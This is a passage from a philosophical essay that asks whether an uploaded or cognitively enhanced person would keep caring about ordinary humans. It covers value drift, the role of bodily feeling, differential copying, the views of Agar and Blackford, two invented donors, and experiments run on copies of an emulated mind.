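An altruist might answer that he values happy, engaged, thinking beings for their own sake, and that humans are such beings whether or not uploads exist. The sceptic can ask how he knows this value is terminal, and the altruist would have to test it as Mara has tested hers. His answer also means that he values humans as one example of a wider kind. If uploads are happy, thinking beings too, he may come to spend most of his effort on them without any change in his values.

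### A mind without a body

Most people spend much of the day sleeping, eating, exercising and earning money to support themselves and their families. Some conclude that these needs largely define what humans want, so a mind that never felt hungry or tired would want other things and might lose its allegiance to humanity. They add that affection is useful to people because they are fragile and depend on one another's care, and that a program that can't starve has less use for it.

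However, the cause of a concern needn't be its aim. People may have become affectionate because their ancestors needed care, even if they don't show affection in order to receive care. We don't expect a well-fed student with a safe home to care less about others because she rarely thinks about survival. An upload's deeper aims wouldn't obviously change either if it paid for computer time instead of rent.

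These replies are weaker if bodily feelings sustain the concern. The well-fed student's stomach still tightens when she hears bad news. People with spinal injuries, and people who have never felt pain, can respond to others' suffering, but they all have living bodies, whereas an upload might have no heartbeat or hormones. Chemicals can change how the same brain works, as alcohol does, so a perfect map of Mara's neurons would not be enough if the engineers left out the chemicals that normally act on them.

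The engineers could simulate a body as well, including hunger, tiredness and a racing heart. They would need to know which sensations matter, or include them all. The upload might then start switching them off. Hunger is unpleasant and would no longer serve a purpose, and she might reasonably think she could help children just as well without the tightness in her stomach when she reads about an outbreak. She might discover too late that this feeling had been part of what moved her to help, or never discover it because by then she wouldn't mind.

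Others argue that an upload is by definition no longer part of humanity, because a simulated person isn't a human being, just as simulated wood isn't wood. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "human", but we can't infer from it how an upload would treat people. The definition matters mainly if Mara's concern is loyalty to a group and she defines the group this way.

The definition also affects what an upload would try to protect. If someone copied every human being into a computer and then killed all the originals, some people would say that humanity had been destroyed, whatever the copies wanted. Others would say that some of what they valued about humanity had survived, as some of an 18-year-old survives in the 80-year-old she becomes. An upload who held the second view might care deeply about humanity and still see less reason to keep people's bodies alive.

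### Different company and a faster clock

*Value drift threat models* argues that a "rapid permanent change of environment" is enough to make values drift, even if the mind itself doesn't change. People learn their values in familiar situations and have to extend them to strange ones without much guidance. A person who has always helped her neighbours may not know what that requires when her neighbours are a million copies of herself.

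Speed would change an upload's company even if nobody intended it to. At a thousand times normal speed, a ten-minute telephone call with her sister would last about a week for her. She would probably talk mostly to other uploads, and ordinary people would be something like distant correspondents. Other uploads would help sustain her concern for ordinary people if they admired it, but if they thought uploads were superior, she would hear that every day. The Bennington graduates kept their political views partly by choosing friends who shared them, and an upload would have fewer old friends to choose from.

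The population could also become less altruistic without any individual changing her mind. Suppose there are 99 uploads who spend half their income on vaccinations and one who spends everything on making copies of herself. The altruists double in number every two years, while she and her copies double every year. After ten years there are 3,168 altruists and 1,024 copies of her. After twenty years there are about 101,000 altruists and 1,049,000 copies, so the altruists' share has fallen from 99 to about 9 per cent.

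This example assumes that only money limits copying and that altruists gain nothing from helping. Laws might restrict copying, or altruists might multiply faster because others trusted them. But if the uploads who cared least about ordinary people copied themselves the most, Mara's upload would live among more and more uploads who didn't share her concern. That could weaken her concern even though no one had altered her program.

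### Tedious company and insects

Augmentation raises a different worry, which is that a vastly more intelligent Mara might find ordinary people tedious. Living among them might be like being at a party she could never leave, where she could predict every word of the conversation. Some people doubt that anyone in that position could still feel altruistic towards them.

Someone can want to get away from people and still care what happens to them. Boredom could end Mara's concern for strangers if she cares about them because she enjoys people, but it gives her no reason to stop caring if she wants them not to suffer. Even then, avoiding them might gradually make her think about them less.

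A second analogy is with insects. Most people neither love nor hate individual insects, which seem too far beneath them to matter. If the engineers made the gap between Mara and other people just as large, she might become just as indifferent to humanity.

One reply is that Mara would have been an ordinary person herself. Someone who remembered being an insect, and knew that other insects could become human, would probably think insects' lives mattered more than people do now. The pessimist can answer that an enhanced Mara might remember ordinary life about as poorly as adults remember being newborn, or remember it perfectly and find little in it worth keeping. *Changing Emotions* suggests a further problem, which is that a memory is a record made for particular brain circuits. If augmentation replaced those circuits, Mara might know that she had once been frightened in hospital but be unable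 to recall what the fear was like.

Another reply is that adults are far more intelligent than five-day-old babies and still don't want them to suffer. They may care only mildly about babies in general, but much more when they think about a particular one. However, people probably have an inborn tendency to care for babies, and an enhanced mind might not keep it or extend it to ordinary adults. Some people already prefer to have nothing to do with babies.

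The insect analogy also depends on why people ignore insects. Many do so because they doubt that insects feel much. An enhanced Mara would have no such doubt about humans, since she would know that she had felt pain as one. Mara can ask herself whether she would start stepping around ants if she became convinced that they suffer as much as dogs. If she would, she ignores them now because she doubts that they feel much, and being cleverer wouldn't make her doubt that people do. If she would still ignore them because they are so simple, she has more reason to worry that she would ignore people once enhanced.

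Some people think that the values of a much more intelligent mind are unpredictable. One of them suspects that doubling his intelligence overnight would radically change his values within hours, and that multiplying it by ten would give him values he couldn't now understand. A pessimist adds that such a mind could value countless things, so the chance that it would value ordinary people must be tiny.

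That conclusion follows only if the new values are almost unrelated to the old ones. An enhanced Mara would begin with Mara's values, so concern for people would be far more likely than, say, a passion for crystals. If her future values are beyond our understanding, we also can't be confident that they would exclude concern for people. And some kinds of augmentation, such as a larger short-term memory, might hardly affect her values.

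### Why a brain is hard to upgrade

Even if greater intelligence gave Mara no reason to stop caring about people, the engineers might damage her concern for them while trying to increase her intelligence. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. If the engineers enlarge one part, its signals may overwhelm those from other parts, including signals that affect how she feels about people.

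Williams syndrome may be an example. It results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, and people who have it are exceptionally sociable and, as children, don't show the usual fear of strangers. They struggle with many mental tasks, especially those involving shapes, but speak comparatively well. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon points out that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual in these people, while the frontal lobes are spared. He suggests that frontal signals, including some social emotions, therefore have more influence than in other brains. If so, changing the relative size of brain regions can change how a person feels about everyone she meets.

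The explanation is uncertain. People with Williams syndrome might speak well because speech is one of the few skills they can practise successfully, though practice wouldn't explain why they don't fear strangers. Their language also contains more errors than casual listeners notice. And in Williams syndrome part of the brain shrank, whereas the engineers would enlarge something. If the example is any guide, it suggests that Mara could become friendlier as easily as colder. She might also become friendlier without becoming more altruistic, since a person can enjoy meeting strangers and do nothing for those she never meets.

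A series of upgrades would be riskier than one. The brain may tolerate the first change, but each later one takes it further from the conditions in which it evolved. Some kinds of damage might take months to appear. Mara's goals could also shift so slightly each time that she never noticed. If she did notice, she might not object because, as *Changing Emotions* warns, someone who has made the wrong change to her emotions won't want to change back.

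People often recover abilities after a brain injury as other regions take over, and a brain might also adapt to small upgrades if it had years between them. Engineers also have resources that evolution lacked. tsvibt discusses "Algernon's law", the idea that any simple change that made people more intelligent must have some disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it. But the disadvantage might no longer matter. For example, a brain that needed much more food would have been a serious problem for a hunter-gatherer, but not for Mara.

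This is some reassurance about her health but less about her altruism. Evolution favoured traits that helped people have descendants and never selected for concern for strangers on another continent, so an upgrade could be harmless by that standard and still remove that concern.

The engineers' goals also matter. A contributor to *Value drift threat models* expects that someone who made him superintelligent without caring about his values would probably destroy many of them. If Mara's engineers measure only her reasoning, they have no reason to stop when her concern for others begins to fall.

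### Agar's limit and tsvibt's hope

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should avoid such changes altogether. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar accepts *moderate* enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. Agar rejects *radical* enhancement, which raises them far higher, for example to an intellect that dramatically exceeds Einstein's. He argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for human beings that they might not have for other species, and that people who became something else could lose what they now rightly value.

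His worries about greatly extended lives come closest to Mara's question. He thinks such lives might weaken people's attachments to their loved ones and favourite causes, even without any damage to the brain. Mara has been giving for fifteen years, a large part of her adult life, but if she lived for ten thousand years, that might come to seem like a hobby she had at school.

Blackford doubts that human values count against enhancement as clearly as Agar supposes, because people's values differ widely and many people dislike their limits and want to exceed them. He also thinks the effects of enhancement would depend on the details, since some radically enhanced people might still marry and have children with ordinary ones. But he shares a version of Agar's worry, that cooperation could break down if enhanced and ordinary people lost the spontaneous empathy people now tend to feel for one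 another. He recommends gradual change, even for those who welcome radical enhancement.

Agar's argument is mainly about whether to choose enhancement, and neither philosopher has data on what enhancement would do. The argument is still useful to Mara because it identifies a kind of loss that she might welcome once it had happened. If the enhanced Mara felt she had outgrown her concern for vaccinations, her satisfaction wouldn't show that the earlier Mara had been wrong to care.

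*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) offers a more hopeful argument, defending human intelligence amplification mainly as a way to reduce the danger from AI. It argues that good values depend partly on understanding, and that more intelligent people would be better at the difficult task of working out what is good. People who had more than they needed could also more easily care about others and about the distant future.

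This seems right about someone who already cares. A more intelligent Mara might see, for example, that she had neglected a disease because its victims were less appealing. But the studies of psychopathic offenders suggest that understanding doesn't create concern in someone who lacks it. tsvibt also warns that if only a few people had access to a powerful technology, they might depart from the morality of the majority, who could no longer restrain them. Mara would therefore be less dangerous to others as one of a million enhanced people than as the only one.

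### Ruth and Omar

Two invented donors show how the same change could affect altruists differently. Ruth gives because she feels for people. When she reads about a sick child, she wants the child to get well for the child's own sake. Omar rarely feels much when he reads such stories. He gives because he believes everyone should relieve suffering wherever they can, and upholding this principle is his terminal aim. Neither needs humanity for anything else, so their giving doesn't depend on beliefs about means. The predictions in the table are inferences from these descriptions, not data.

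| Change | Ruth, moved by sympathy | Omar, moved by principle |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy with a simulated body and familiar company | Cares as before | Acts as before |
| Loss of bodily feeling | May stop being moved by bad news | Probably continues, if he still cares about living by the principle |
| New company and greater speed | May lose touch with the people she feels for | May be argued out of the principle, or apply it mostly to uploads |
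| Augmentation | Depends on whether her social feelings survive the upgrade | Depends on whether he still accepts the principle, and on what he thinks it requires |

Ruth's altruism depends mainly on her feelings and the brain systems behind them, so losing bodily feeling is the greatest danger to it. She might then fully understand that a child was ill and feel no wish to help. Spending most of her time with faster uploads would threaten her altruism more slowly. She might come to feel for them as warmly as she once felt for children in clinics, and hardly ever think of the children.

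Omar's altruism depends mainly on his commitment to a principle, so he could lose his body and still know what the principle requires. But people can know what is right and not care, and if his wish to live by the principle depends on feelings he has never noticed, such as discomfort at being unfair, he could lose that wish along with his body. He is also more exposed to argument. If enhancement made him cleverer, he might find a real mistake in his principle, or he might find an excuse for abandoning it and be better than before at making that excuse convincing.

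Following the principle faithfully could also lead him away from helping humanity. If a billion uploads were in distress and he could help them more cheaply than children, he would help the uploads and stop donating to the vaccination programme. Ruth, who cares about particular children, might go on paying for their vaccines.

Someone with both motives would be better protected than Omar or Ruth against most single changes. Mara could try to find out which of the two she resembles by noticing what she does on days when the news doesn't move her. If she gives anyway because she thinks she should, she is somewhat like Omar. If she puts the letter aside until she feels something, she is more like Ruth.

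### Trying the change on a copy

An upload would also allow experiments that are impossible with living people. tsvibt notes that engineers could repeat an emulated brain's computations exactly and compare versions that differ in one component. They could start two copies of Mara from the same moment, give only one of them bodily sensations, and offer both the same chances to help strangers. If both kept helping for years, bodily feeling would not be necessary for her concern. They could use other pairs to test the effects of new company or a small increase in intelligence. If the copies ran at a thousand times normal speed, ten years of their lives would take less than four days.

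The copies might guess that they were in an experiment and behave generously to pass, so the engineers would have to make some of the choices seem private, as Batson's group did with Janet's envelopes. Each copy might also be a person, with Mara's wish to go on living. Some people would see deleting a copy after a day as no worse than forgetting that day, but others would see it as killing someone. If Mara isn't sure which view is right, she has an altruistic reason to refuse the experiment, or to insist that every copy be allowed to go on living afterwards.

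She should also decide in advance what would count as failure and who may restore an earlier version of her. If the enhanced Mara decides whether to restore the earlier version, the change will have altered the person judging it. She could instead give that decision to her friend, as the young Russian gave his to his wife, and ask her friend to listen to the enhanced Mara's reasons before deciding.
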